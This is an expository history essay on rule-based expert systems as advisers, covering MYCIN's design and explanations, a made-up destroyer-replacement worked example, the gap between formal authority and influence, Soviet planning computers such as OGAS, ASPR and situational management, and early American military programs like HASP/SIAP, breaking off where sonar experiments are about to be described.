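# Expert systems as advisers in military and state planning, and why people kept the final choice

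## What an expert system is and what it means to keep the final choice

An expert system is a computer program that applies specialists' knowledge, usually written as if-then rules, to a particular case and can show which rules it used. American researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, for chemistry and medicine. From the 1970s, armed forces and planning bodies in the United States, the Soviet Union and China adopted the idea, along with several related kinds of program, for decisions that no formula could settle. The programs proposed options and gave reasons for them, and officers and officials made the decisions.

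The military became interested in expert systems for work in which information is uncertain and procedures are hard to define. *Expert system technology for the military*, an article in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, covers allocating resources, reading radar images, repairing electronics, estimating an adversary's position and intentions, and battle management. Battle management was the 1980s American term for computer help in tracking forces, comparing options and planning operations.

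### The parts of the program

Much of the vocabulary of expert systems comes from MYCIN, a program that a team at Stanford University began in 1972 to advise physicians on drugs for serious bacterial infections. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects a decade of work on it. The book's opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, describes two main parts of an expert system. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules of the subject, and the inference engine applies those rules to a case to draw conclusions. Other subprograms surround this core, and for an adviser the important one is the explanation facility, which answers a user's questions about why the program needs a fact or how it reached a conclusion.

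Because the rules are separate from the engine, a specialist can change a bad rule without altering the rest of the program. MYCIN grew this way from about 200 rules in 1975 to about 500.

Extracting rules from specialists is called knowledge engineering, a term the MYCIN team credited to their Stanford colleague Edward Feigenbaum. The programmers, who were not infectious disease experts, pressed the physicians to justify their questions and decisions, and turned each piece of reasoning into a rule. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, the physicians could read and criticise the rules without difficulty. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, kept a prototype running so that they could see the consequences of what they had said at each meeting. The rules still captured only part of what a few people knew. William Clancey, who joined the project as a student, labelled his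 printout of them "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he thought a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

An inference engine can work through its rules in either direction. Suppose it has two rules, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". In forward chaining, the engine starts from the data. Given A, it concludes B, and from B it concludes C. In backward chaining, it starts from a goal. To determine whether C is true, it finds the rule that ends in C, which requires B, then looks for a rule that ends in B, which requires A, and prints a question to the user about A. The logic is the same, but the user's experience is very different. Forward chaining suits a program that receives a stream of reports, while backward chaining produces a consultation in which the program requests facts only when its current goal requires them. MYCIN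 relied mainly on backward chaining.

### A worked example: replacing a ship

Suppose that the destroyer Alder breaks down on an anti-submarine patrol and a staff officer has to find another ship that can reach the station within 48 hours. (The US Pacific Fleet's FRESH system dealt with problems of this type in the 1980s.) The case and its numbers are invented. The knowledge base holds five rules:

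- Capability: if a ship carries a helicopter and its towed sonar works, then it is capable of the patrol (0.9).
- Readiness: if a ship reports no major fault and its crew has finished its training cycle, then it is ready (0.8).
- Sailing time: if distance divided by speed is no more than the hours allowed, then the ship can arrive in time (1.0).
- Selection: if a ship is capable, is ready and can arrive in time, then it is a suitable replacement (0.9).
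- Experience: if a ship is capable, can arrive in time and has patrolled the same waters in the past year, then it is a suitable replacement (0.4).

Three ships are free:

| | Birch | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | yes | yes | yes |
| Working towed sonar | yes | yes | no |
| Major fault | none | none | none |
| Training cycle finished | yes | yes | yes |
| Distance (nautical miles) | 600 | 900 | 200 |
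| Sailing time at 20 knots | 30 hours | 45 hours | 10 hours |
| Same waters in past year | yes | no | no |

The figures in brackets after the rules are certainty factors. MYCIN's designers introduced them because the physicians kept using phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", which a plain if-then rule cannot express. The teaching notes *Certainty Factor Meaning* give the scale as running from −1 (definitely false) through 0 (no information) to +1 (definitely true). A rule's factor is how strongly its conclusion holds if its conditions are certain. If the conditions are uncertain, the engine multiplies the rule's factor by the certainty of the weakest condition. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive strengths *x* and *y*, the combined strength is *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so further supporting evidence moves the total towards 1 but never past it.

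The goal is a suitable replacement. Two rules, selection and experience, lead to that conclusion. The engine works back from them to capability, readiness and sailing time, printing questions as it goes. For Birch, the conditions of all five rules hold, so all five fire. Birch scores 0.9 for capability, 0.8 for readiness and 1.0 for arrival. The lowest score is 0.8, so the selection rule gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The experience rule gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Combined, they give 0.72 + 0.36 × 0.28, or about 0.82. Cedar has no recent experience of the area, so it stays at 0.72. Elm is ruled out because it has no working sonar. The program recommends Birch and lists Cedar second.

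The officer can question this, as the user does in a MYCIN session that Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. When the program asks about the state of Birch's sonar, the officer types WHY. The program replies that its goal is to determine whether Birch is capable of the patrol, and it gives the rule that makes the answer relevant. Birch is already known to carry a helicopter, and if its sonar also works, there is strong evidence (0.9) that the ship is capable. If the officer types WHY again, the explanation moves up one level, to the selection rule and the search for a replacement.

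HOW goes down the chain. If the officer asks how the program established that Birch is ready, it displays the readiness rule and the two facts that satisfied it. If the officer then asks how it established that Birch has no major fault, the answer is that the officer entered that fact. (MYCIN's wording was "You said so".) The program can do this without understanding ships, because it keeps a record of each goal it pursued and each rule it tried, and translates the rules into English from templates.

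### How much weight the numbers bear

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the chapter of the MYCIN book on certainty factors, acknowledges that most of them mixed probability with costs and benefits, so a score of 0.82 against 0.72 is not a measurement of likelihood alone. The rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients, for instance, partly because that organism often kills and resists common drugs. A user who saw only the number could not tell how much of it reflected caution rather than likelihood.

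This mattered less for MYCIN than one might expect. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor in the rules to a coarser scale. With five intervals between 0 and 1, the recommended treatment did not change in any case. With two intervals, so that each positive factor became 0, 0.5 or 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three. According to the chapter, this is because one drug covers many organisms, so a roughly correct list still leads to the right prescription.

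The ship case lacks that margin for error, since only one ship will sail. The same chapter accepts a critic's point that certainty factors would be a doubtful guide if MYCIN had needed a single best diagnosis instead of a group of leading candidates. By that reasoning, the officer should read the output as "Birch or Cedar", even though the screen shows a winner. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020), a history of work funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, reports that such early methods gave anomalous results in important situations. Researchers moved to Bayesian networks, which represent the dependencies between uncertain facts as explicit probabilities. Shortliffe, who invented certainty factors, came to a similar view. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, found that these networks overcome many of the limitations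 of certainty factors.

### A fact outside the rules

Now suppose a storm lies across Birch's route. Going around it lengthens the trip from 600 to 1,100 nautical miles, which takes 55 hours at 20 knots, so Birch will miss the deadline. No rule mentions weather, so the sailing-time rule still divides 600 by 20, and the program still recommends Birch at 0.82. With the true sailing time, neither the selection rule nor the experience rule would have fired for Birch, and the program would have listed only Cedar, whose route is clear.

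The officer may know about the storm and still have nowhere to enter it, because a backward-chaining program requests only the facts that its rules mention. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN book, says the main disadvantage of this method was that users could not interrupt to volunteer information. An officer who understands the sailing-time rule can get round it by typing 1,100 miles as the distance, but only after learning of the storm and noticing that the rule ignores it. HOW helps a little, since it displays the division of 600 by 20, and a careful reader may notice that the storm is missing. But the explanation facility can display only the rules in the program, so it cannot list considerations that nobody wrote down.

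Adding a weather rule would fix this case but not the next one the rules fail to cover. *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends the method for problems that fit a "closed world", where a vocabulary small enough to write down covers whatever comes up. Within such a world, overlapping evidence offers some protection. A fever and a high white cell count both point to a severe infection, so the result may still be right if one line of reasoning has a gap. But according to the chapter, there is no smooth way to correct for a missing concept. The sea is a less closed world than a hospital laboratory, and in war an opponent has good reason to do what the rule-writers did not foresee.

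### MYCIN and the professional who decides

MYCIN's designers modelled it on a specialist called in for an opinion, who asks about the patient and recommends a treatment but leaves the decision to the doctor in charge. The program's ability to explain itself came about almost by accident. Shortliffe had written a debugging command that displayed the current rule in code, and the team realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis, another member of the team, turned it into the WHY command and added a HOW command.

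The team later gave several reasons for wanting explanations, and two of them can conflict. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* says that physicians are morally and legally responsible for their actions, so they must understand a recommendation well enough to answer for acting on it. It also lists persuasion, because a user who sees reasonable steps is more likely to trust the conclusion. An explanation can therefore help someone reject bad advice, but it can also make bad advice easier to accept. For example, an officer who reads that Birch is capable, ready and thirty hours away may find those reasons convincing enough to stop considering the weather.

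MYCIN's explanations were also limited to its rules. The program could show that it had used a rule, but it mostly lacked what the chapter calls support knowledge, the mechanism that makes the rule true. In the ship case, HOW would show that readiness depends on the training cycle, but the officer would already have to know why an unfinished cycle matters and whether it matters for this patrol.

Physicians seem to have wanted an adviser on these terms. In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe had 146 physicians rate fifteen possible demands on a consultation program from −2 to +2. The physicians rated the ability to explain its advice highest (1.42). They did not insist that the program never make a wrong diagnosis (−0.45), and they were most opposed to its becoming the standard for acceptable practice (−0.80). More than half of them had signed up for a course on medical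 computing, but the demands varied little between groups of physicians.

These opinions were about a hypothetical system. The team had meant to try MYCIN on the hospital wards but never did, and it retired the infectious disease knowledge base in 1978, even though the program's decisions had done very well in studies. Later builders inherited the pattern of a program that explains its advice to a professional, who then decides. They had good evidence about the quality of the advice but almost none about how it would affect decisions in daily use.

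### Optimisation, simulation and decision support

Many historical systems called "expert systems" were partly another kind of program, such as an optimisation program, a simulation or a plain decision support system. For the missing destroyer, an optimisation program would search for the assignment of ships that minimises a chosen quantity, such as the total hours for which any station in the fleet stands empty, within a set of constraints. If the method is exact, the answer is provably the best for that quantity, which rules of thumb cannot guarantee, but someone still had to choose the quantity. A simulation would move the ships forward in time to predict what happens to the other patrols if Birch leaves, and the officer would draw the conclusion. A plain decision support system would display positions, faults and sailing times and leave the officer to compare them.

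The boundaries were loose even at the time. Fedra and Otway (1986), in *Advanced Decision-Oriented Software for the Management of Hazardous Substances*, noted that almost any computer system, from a database to an optimiser, could count as decision support. Their own prototype, for officials who regulate dangerous chemicals, combined databases, simulation and optimisation models, and tools for weighing goals against each other. Its user interface used expert-system techniques to help people without technical training select a model, set it up and interpret the output. In such a system, explaining the rules may do little to explain the result, because the simulation or the optimiser produced it.

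Fedra and Otway also noticed that an expert system removes the human specialist from the consultation. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to military and industrial planning, traditionally believed that an adviser must work close to the person with the problem. Expert systems rest on the opposite assumption, that people can condense an adviser's expertise and consult it later without the adviser present. The user then can't tell the adviser about circumstances such as the storm.

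### Final choice and influence

The final choice is the formal authority to accept, change or reject a recommendation. Influence is how much a recommendation changes the decision, whoever holds that authority. In the example, the staff officer always has the final choice of ship, but if the database had omitted Cedar, the officer would have had only one ship to choose from. A program can also influence the decision by listing one option first, or by answering so quickly that a two-hour check by the staff looks like a delay. Another source of influence is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, without checking other evidence.

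Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, argued that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. They distinguished four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A navy could fully automate the collection and analysis of ship reports, leave selection and orders entirely to officers, and still have handed the machine much of what determines the decision.

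A simple scale for the ship case shows how far a program's role can grow:

1. It supplies data on every ship.
2. It lists the ships that meet the requirements.
3. It ranks them.
4. It recommends one and gives reasons.
5. It drafts the order and sends it once the officer approves.
6. It sends the order after a fixed time unless the officer stops it.

The officer has the same formal authority from the first step to the fifth, because nothing happens without a human decision. At the sixth, the officer can only veto, and the system's choice goes ahead if the officer does not object. The system's influence does not necessarily increase with each step. A data display may settle the choice by leaving out Cedar, and an officer who knows the fleet well may ignore a fully argued recommendation.

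The rate at which people accept advice also does not measure its influence. An officer who would have sent Birch anyway agrees with the program every time without being influenced by it. If an officer rejects Birch for Cedar, but would have thought of a fourth ship had the screen not offered three, the program has influenced the choice even though the log records a rejection. To measure influence, one has to know what the same people would have decided without the program. This requires comparing similar cases with and without the advice, or comparing the officer's final choice with one recorded before the recommendation appeared.

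## Soviet economic planning and artificial intelligence, 1960s to 1991

The largest decision that Soviet scientists hoped to support with computers was the plan for the whole economy. Gosplan, the state planning committee, had to turn the goals of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, into a consistent set of production targets. Max Grunberg explains in P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* that industrial ministries divided the targets among their enterprises and added up the reports the enterprises sent back. Gerovitch (2008), a historian of Soviet computing, describes how planners in the 1950s struggled to set a quota for every economic unit and distribute the output while the plan kept changing.

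### OGAS and Gosplan's own system

In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, director of the Ukrainian Institute of Cybernetics, proposed the most ambitious remedy, a national computer network for managing the economy called OGAS. According to the P2P Foundation's online encyclopedia entry *OGAS*, the design had a computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 in other large cities and up to 20,000 terminals at important economic sites. Any terminal could have reached any other over existing telephone lines. Glushkov also wanted the network to carry electronic payments, as a step towards an economy without money. An earlier proposal by Anatoly Kitov had failed in 1959 because the military feared having to share information with civilian planners.

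OGAS remained a proposal. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters describes numerous failed attempts to build a nationwide network between 1959 and 1989. Enterprises and ministries did install separate computer systems, known by the Russian initials ASU, for "automated control system". CIA analysts noted in a declassified report that the term could mean anything from simple bookkeeping to processing data for the whole economy.

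Gosplan's version was the automated system of planning calculations, or ASPR. Safronov (2019), in *The Gosplan Automated Planning System as a Necessary Step*, reconstructed its history from archives and interviews with former heads of Gosplan's computing centre. In this account, ASPR was a tactical move in a contest over who would run OGAS. Because ASPR was internal, Gosplan could keep other agencies out while building it. Once it was running, Gosplan cited its results to insist that other agencies connect their systems to it. Safronov therefore disputes the usual view that nothing came of OGAS.

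V. V. Shcherbinkin and Ya. M. Urinson described the core of ASPR, the "central task complex", in a 1986 article translated in JPRS's *USSR Report Cybernetics, Computers and Automation Technology* (1987), a collection from the US government's translation service. Developers began building the complex in 1981, and it grew to 258 calculations in 37 Gosplan departments. Of these, 199 dealt with single branches of the economy and only eight with the economy as a whole. All used one list of 218 industrial and 17 agricultural products, so that one department's figures would fit another's. After a trial in 1983, Gosplan used the complex to prepare economic guidelines up to 2000 and alternative drafts of the five-year plan for 1986 to 1990.

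Most of the calculations went into balances, which check that the planned supply of each product covers its uses. An input-output model does this for many products at once. Its simplest form is the equation *x* = *Ax* + *y*, where *x* lists the total output of each product, *y* lists what must be left for final use, and *A* lists how much of each product is needed to make one unit of each other product. As an invented example, suppose that making a tonne of steel takes 0.5 tonnes of coal, and mining a tonne of coal takes 0.02 tonnes of steel in equipment. If the leadership wants 100 million tonnes of steel and 50 million tonnes of coal for final use, the steelworks must produce about 102 million tonnes and the mines about 101 million.

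The model works out what a goal requires, but people have to supply the goal. Shcherbinkin and Urinson acknowledged that targets for the population's welfare entered the complex from outside, and that the calculations ignored the effect of living standards on production. They also wrote that strict algorithms covered only a limited number of planning tasks, mostly simple ones, and wanted ways to automate the expert part of the work. (Chinese planning bodies would try this with expert systems from the mid-1980s.)

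The Ukrainian branch of Gosplan tested a system in which the planner could correct the computer's figures. In a paper also in the JPRS collection, M. T. Matveyev and V. V. Kiyan explained the procedure with a network of eleven linked figures. A planner changes figure 7. The computer recalculates figures 8 to 11, which depend on it, and displays the old and new values in rows marked WAS and BECOMES. If the planner accepts the new values, the computer turns to figures 5 and 6, from which it had calculated figure 7, and displays rows marked IS and MUST BE. The planner decides which of them to alter, and the process continues back to the original data.

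This is a little like forward and backward chaining, with arithmetic in place of rules. It left the planner in charge of every change, and it could reveal the cost of a politically attractive target. But a planner could also start with the desired result and adjust the inputs until they supported it. In that case the computer would make the plan more consistent but have little influence on its aims.

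### Why a computer could assist thought but not think

The academic researchers who adopted the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1970s also worked mainly on management, and they regarded the computer as a tool. Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (2023), traces this view to the debates of the 1950s and 1960s over cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Soviet computer advice also extended beyond the economy; the KGB had VRYAN, a computer model for warning of nuclear attack.

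One argument was that calculation is mechanical, while science, engineering and art produce new ideas, and that a computer can only reproduce patterns people have given it, so its apparent creativity belongs to them. Germogen Pospelov, the chief organiser of Soviet AI, applied this argument to chess in 1985. He regarded a tournament with a computer as a contest between programmers, who had put their own art into the program.

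The other argument was that human thought is social. People learn to think by taking part in a language and culture that many generations have made, so copying the logic of an individual mind cannot reproduce thought. The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov held this view, as did Yury Lotman, a scholar of signs and culture who was enthusiastic about cybernetics. Because both critics and supporters of cybernetics held this view, Kirtchik doubts that ideological pressure alone explains it.

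The science fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov had put the case in a 1961 story. In it, 1,400 young mathematicians fill a stadium and pass ones and zeros to each other for several hours according to fixed instructions. The organiser then reveals that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. None of them had any idea what they were doing, and the organiser concludes that a machine made of such parts cannot think. (The American philosopher John Searle published a similar argument, the "Chinese room", in 1980.)

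The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave a reason to doubt this inference in a lecture the same year, arguing that a system of very many elements, each doing only arithmetic, can acquire qualitatively new properties. If so, we cannot infer what the stadium as a whole can do from the ignorance of each person in it. He thought it possible in principle to model the mind, but was very sceptical about the machines of his day.

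In 1986, Germogen Pospelov, a former air force general and specialist in automatic control, asked the Academy of Sciences to expand the field of artificial intelligence. He also told the Academy that artificial intelligence, taken literally, "does not exist and will not exist". He was promoting computers as a means of managing large systems, so his case did not depend on machines that think. He warned that the country was falling behind in computing, and estimated that 250 people worked on AI in the Soviet Union, while the United States probably had several thousand. The Academy established a Council on Artificial Intelligence the following year.

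Both arguments support keeping people involved, especially when something happens that nobody programmed for. They do not show that people will control the outcome, because a program can influence a decision without thinking. Kirtchik notices a related tension in the Soviet programme. Its intelligent machine was supposed to take control where complexity overwhelmed a human, which is also where the user is least able to check the machine.

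Economists came to a similar position after automated control systems disappointed them. In the early 1970s, many specialists had defined such a system as a new system of economic management that would grow out of the old one. V. I. Danilov-Danilyan argued in 1986, in another article that JPRS translated, that specialists should drop this definition because the results had fallen far short of expectations and the systems in practice supplied information to managers. He compared them to American decision support systems. He thought that a technical process could be fully automated but an organisation could not, because people in an organisation both manage and are managed, and their understanding of the system can change how it develops.

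Danilov-Danilyan also explained how much choice an optimisation program left to the planner. A linear program finds the quantities *x* that make a total *cx* as large as possible within a set of limits, *Ax* ≤ *b*. The result is guaranteed to be the best for given values of *A*, *b* and *c*. In real planning, however, the data are inaccurate and the preferences unclear, so the expert has a set of plausible problems. The expert solves several of them, then either chooses the plan that looks best or combines parts of different plans.

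The selected plan is optimal only for its own version of the problem and may break the limits of another plausible version. Danilov-Danilyan suggested calling it "optimised" instead of "optimal". No formula determined which version to pick, so the expert chose by judgment, even if the printout looked like a mathematical result.

### Situational management

The mathematician Dmitry Pospelov tried to build this kind of judgment into the program. From the mid-1960s he developed situational management, a method of controlling complex systems by describing and classifying situations in words as well as numbers. He drew on the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin's studies of railway dispatchers. He intended the method for systems such as a seaport or a city. Such systems are often unique, nobody can state their purpose as a formula to maximise, and some of their parts are people with free will.

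An invented case shows the steps. A trawler with a perishable catch reaches a fishing port while other ships fill both refrigerated berths.

1. **Describe the situation.** The program records objects and the relations between them in a semi-formal language: the trawler is waiting, ship B occupies berth 2, the lorries for the fish are "quite far" away. Pospelov developed what he called pseudo-physical logics for reasoning with such everyday terms of space, time and cause.
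2. **Classify it.** The program discards details that do not affect the decision, such as the trawler's name, and reaches a more general description: an urgent ship has arrived and there is no suitable berth.
3. **Match it to a type of decision.** This class of situation may call for moving a less urgent ship. It may also fit a second class, in which the port unloads the fish at an ordinary berth straight into lorries. A component called the extrapolator estimates what would follow from each decision, so that the dispatcher can compare them.
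4. **Let the operator correct it.** The dispatcher may know that ship B will leave within the hour and decide to wait. The developers can then add the expected departure to the description, or change the classes so that the program separates the two situations next time.

The third step assigns each situation to one or more classes, whereas an ordinary classification assigns each item to exactly one. The method allows several classes because, as Галаган, Харлай and colleagues explain in an article on communication networks, there may be no single most useful decision for a situation.

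Like Western rule-based systems, situational management relied on specialists' knowledge, stated largely in words. But MYCIN worked back from a goal, while Pospelov's method started with a description of the whole situation. In the case of the broken-down destroyer, this would let the officer mention the storm earlier. That would help only if the language had a term for weather and the classes took it into account. MYCIN also represented doubt with numerical certainty factors, while Pospelov preferred graded words such as "very far" and "neither far nor close". He worked in dialogue with Lotfi Zadeh, the American founder of fuzzy logic, which gives such terms a mathematical form.

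In their 1972 book *Thinking and Automata*, Pushkin and Pospelov disagreed with American AI. They criticized the General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, as a "maze model" because it chose the best path from a given set at each step. In real problems, they objected, people rarely receive the options in advance. Their proposed machine, the giromat, would build a model of its surroundings and construct the maze itself. The objection still partly applies to situational management. A program that assigns situations to known types of decision depends on someone having listed those types, and an unfamiliar crisis may need one that is missing.

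Researchers in Kaliningrad applied the method to the dispatch system of a sea fishing port, according to Kolesnikov's memorial article on Pospelov. Kirtchik mentions applications, or at least experiments, of Soviet AI in industry, organisational management and medical diagnosis, but judges the academic programme far more speculative than its American counterpart. The fourth step is much harder in national planning than in a port. A port dispatcher sees within hours whether a decision worked and can correct the classes, while national planners wait years for the result and may never agree on its cause.

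### Granite and Botvinnik's planning program

Germogen Pospelov tried to bring AI to the higher levels of planning with his Granite project, which he piloted in the 1980s. Granite was meant first to join the separate automated systems of Soviet industry into one network, which its designers described as distributed artificial intelligence. At a higher level, it was meant to coordinate planning and management bodies as they worked on a common problem. Its "intellectual interface" would accept qualitative data and written descriptions of a field of activity as well as numbers, which is why Kirtchik compares it to an expert system. Granite addressed a weakness of the input-output models, which cannot include considerations that nobody can quantify, but it did not progress from a pilot to a working system for the national economy.

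Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer and former world chess champion, based his proposal on chess. The Soviet Union already had a successful chess program, Kaissa, but Soviet AI researchers classed it with operations research because it searched through combinations of moves without imitating human thought. Botvinnik wanted to reproduce a master's reasoning. He described a master's play as a three-level control system, and he and a group of mathematicians tried, with government support, to turn that description into a program called Pioneer.

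In 1979 Botvinnik proposed using Pioneer's method to plan repairs at power stations, and later to plan the national economy for periods of fifteen and twenty-five years. The economic scheme remained a proposal, and Pioneer never became a fully working, competitive chess program. Botvinnik gave up the project a few years before his death in 1995.

Even a strong chess program would have been weak evidence that its method could plan an economy. The analogy made some sense, because chess masters and planners both face far too many possibilities to check and have to examine a few promising ones. Repair scheduling also resembles chess, since the machines and dates are limited and the goal is fairly clear. But a chess player sees the whole board, knows the rules, and agrees with the opponent on what counts as winning. Gosplan had unreliable information about the ministries and enterprises it dealt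 with, and these had aims of their own.

### Why the advice had limited influence

Kushnirsky (1982), in *Soviet Planning*, gives an insider's account of how Gosplan treated advice from models. Before emigrating in 1979, he led a team at the Ukrainian branch of a Gosplan research institute that built economic forecasting models for the five-year plans of the 1970s. Gosplan never put a model's results directly into a plan, though its officials could consider them when preparing targets. Researchers could lose their jobs if Gosplan rejected their results, although in the cases he remembered the research had been very poor. This risk gave researchers a reason to forecast what Gosplan expected. Kushnirsky left before Gosplan introduced the central task complex, so his account does not cover how much attention planners paid to it.

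Historians offer several explanations for why such advice had little influence, and bargaining is the one that would most limit any computer adviser. Rindzevičiūtė (2019), in *The Unlikely Revolutionaries*, draws on research showing that Gosplan settled the annual and five-year plans through informal negotiation with ministries and enterprises, rather than the party leadership simply deciding them. A better calculation at Gosplan would therefore strengthen its argument in the negotiation without determining the result.

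Bargaining could also affect the calculation itself. In the invented steel and coal example, suppose the steel ministry wants a reserve of coal and reports that a tonne of steel takes 0.6 tonnes of coal instead of 0.5. The calculated coal requirement rises from about 101 million tonnes to 111 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the ministry has gained a reserve that looks like a technical necessity.

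Shcherbinkin and Urinson's 1986 article supports this explanation from inside Gosplan. One unsolved problem they listed was that the central task complex had no procedure for settling disagreements between specialists in different departments. They also worried that planners who made decisions from other information would make the data in the complex less reliable. So the complex was used in drafting plans, but that alone does not establish that it changed them. Finding out would require comparing the drafts before and after the calculations, then following the figures through the negotiations.

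A second explanation, which Rindzevičiūtė reports, is that managers resisted automated accounting because it might reveal their illicit activities. Enterprises depended on informal favours to obtain supplies, so accurate records could threaten ordinary operations as well as private gain. Danilov-Danilyan's article suggests a less guilty motive. Outside designers had often created systems and presented them to enterprises as a kind of gift. Enterprises rejected systems that met no need they recognised and took a lot of work to use.

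*Bureaucratic and Technological Limitations of Computerization of Planning in the USSR* (2022), an archival study of the 1960s and 1970s, challenges the idea that officials opposed computers as such. It records distrust among older planners but attributes the delays to technical and organisational problems, including rivalry between agencies that each wanted to lead the project. It concludes that the command economy suffered from a lack of command. This is compatible with resistance in the enterprises, since a factory manager could fear what a national network would reveal while a minister supported the network in the hope of controlling it.

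The third explanation, the shortage of computers, is certainly partly right. Soviet firms had far too few, and even Gosplan ran 128 of its 199 branch calculations on minicomputers that exchanged data with the larger machines by magnetic tape. But by the mid-1980s Gosplan had enough equipment to run the central task complex, and its departments still disagreed. More computers would have made the calculations faster without giving anyone the authority to settle those disputes. *The Failure of Automated System of Planning Calculations* (2022) traces the failure to an earlier cause, the theory and method on which Gosplan based the system.

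The political leadership also directly limited the role of scientific advice. In 1966, Glushkov and Germogen Pospelov proposed that state planning include five- to ten-year forecasts of the economy and technology, which would have given scientific experts a larger part in strategic decisions. Prime Minister Aleksei Kosygin and Dmitrii Ustinov, who oversaw the military industries, supported the proposal, but the Politburo rejected it.

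### Rindzevičiūtė's reply

Rindzevičiūtė accepts that automation fell short but does not think the whole effort failed. In her view, historians have assumed that scientists could gain power only if the party lost it. She argues that decision science, her term for operations research, game theory and systems analysis, changed officials' idea of good government. By the mid-1970s, they discussed administration in terms of feedback and self-regulation. Scientists could also argue that reliable forecasts required agencies to share data, a demand that challenged the secrecy and fragmentation of the Soviet state.

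Nikita Moiseev, a mathematician who helped direct the Academy's Computer Centre in Moscow, described society in a 1970 book as a system of many decision-makers with their own interests and changing goals. He argued that a computer could not take over all their decisions, partly because it could never process information quickly enough to keep up with events. He also thought the parts of a complex system needed some autonomy for the whole to work. In their 1984 book *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*, Dmitry Pospelov and Viktor Varshavsky explored the related idea of control through local interaction. Both ideas were hard to reconcile with central planning.

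Moiseev called the scientists' alternatives "advisory" and left "final decisions" to those "responsible for the country". Rindzevičiūtė sees more influence for the scientists in this arrangement than Moiseev's wording suggests. Leaders who believed the economy was too complex to understand directly would need scientists to represent it for them, and that representation would affect which choices the leaders considered.

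This kind of influence is plausible, but the evidence for it is stronger on what scientists wrote and which institutes they founded than on what officials decided. Rindzevičiūtė herself calls for more research on the effect on economic planning. In at least one case, planners drew on optimisation and systems analysis, for a vast programme of scientific and technical progress covering 1980 to 2000.

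Moiseev did not want leaders to rely on every available model. In 1980 he wrote confidentially to Dzhermen Gvishiani, a senior official in science policy, that econometric forecasts were reliable for no more than a quarter or a year. By the end of the 1980s, reformers were looking to markets to coordinate the economy, and Gosplan closed in 1991.

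## The first military advisory programs, 1975 to 1984

American laboratories started with much smaller decisions than Gosplan's, such as which ships are in a stretch of ocean or which aircraft should fly a mission tomorrow. From the early 1970s the armed forces and DARPA paid them to write down what a few experienced officers and analysts knew about such questions and turn it into programs for military staffs. Five of these programs divided the work between person and machine in different ways:

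| Program | Builder | What the user received |
|---|---|---|
| HASP/SIAP | Stanford University and Systems Control Technology | An interpretation of sonar data, showing which vessels were probably present |
| KNOBS | MITRE | Objections to a mission plan as the officer entered it, and lists of workable choices |
| TATR | RAND | A ranked draft list of airfields to attack |
| BATTLE | Naval Research Laboratory | A recommended assignment of weapons to targets |
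| TACPLAN | Perceptronics | Prompts and planning rules for an officer drawing up a corps defence |

*Artificial Intelligence Applied to the Command, Control, Communications, and Intelligence* (Enyart, 1983), an Army War College study, cites John Cushman, a retired Army general, on how people and computers should divide the work of command. Cushman described command as a cycle of sensing the situation, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. He thought only people should decide, and wanted computers to help only with sensing and understanding. HASP/SIAP stayed within that limit. The other four programs also helped work out what to do, although none of them could give orders.

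### HASP/SIAP and the sonar analysts

HASP and its successor SIAP interpreted sound from underwater microphones. A ship's propellers, shafts and engines give off steady tones, which appear as lines on a chart of frequency against time. Sonar analysts identify the ship from these lines. This is difficult when several ships share a channel, or when the main target is a submarine trying to stay quiet. Conventional statistical processing of all the data seemed too expensive. In 1972, at DARPA's request, researchers from Stanford and the company Systems Control Technology began to study whether analysts' knowledge could replace some of the computation. Their main expert was John Miller, a recently retired officer.

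Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues write in *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* that the team spent the first year learning that its usual method, generating possible answers systematically and eliminating the bad ones, did not suit the problem. The team then borrowed the "blackboard" design of a speech-understanding program at Carnegie Mellon University, in which separate groups of rules read and add to a shared picture of the situation. HASP's picture had several levels, rising from short line segments to lines, sets of related tones, sources such as a propeller, and finally whole vessels. Under one rule, if a new segment matched the line of a sound that had disappeared less than half an hour earlier, the program assigned a confidence of 0.5 to the conclusion that both came from the same source.

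Rules could also work from an expectation down to the data. If an intelligence report placed a certain class of ship in the area and one of that ship's sounds had appeared, the program searched for the others. This saved computation, but Nii and her colleagues warned that a program working from expectations tends to find what it is searching for, and they recommended strong checks.

The program printed both the alternatives and the missing evidence, which left analysts room to doubt its results. In one example, it listed four possible classes for a vessel, code-named Cherry, Iris, Tulip and Poppy, with weights of 8.4, 6.9, 6.2 and 4.8. It also reported that a Cherry-class ship should show a particular feature in its propeller sound, which had not yet appeared.

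MYCIN's method of explaining a conclusion by retracing the rules did not work here. This program dealt with all the ships together, while analysts wanted the reasons for one ship at a time and only the important steps. The team wrote further rules to select events from the history of the program's run and put them in a sensible order. The explanations became easier to follow, but they depended on a second set of judgments about what an analyst needed to know.

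HASP, which ended in 1975, still relied on people to pick out the line segments from the signals. SIAP, begun in 1976, automated that step. MITRE, a non-profit engineering company that works mainly for the US government, compared the program with two expert sonar analysts in three experiments between December 1976 and March 1978:

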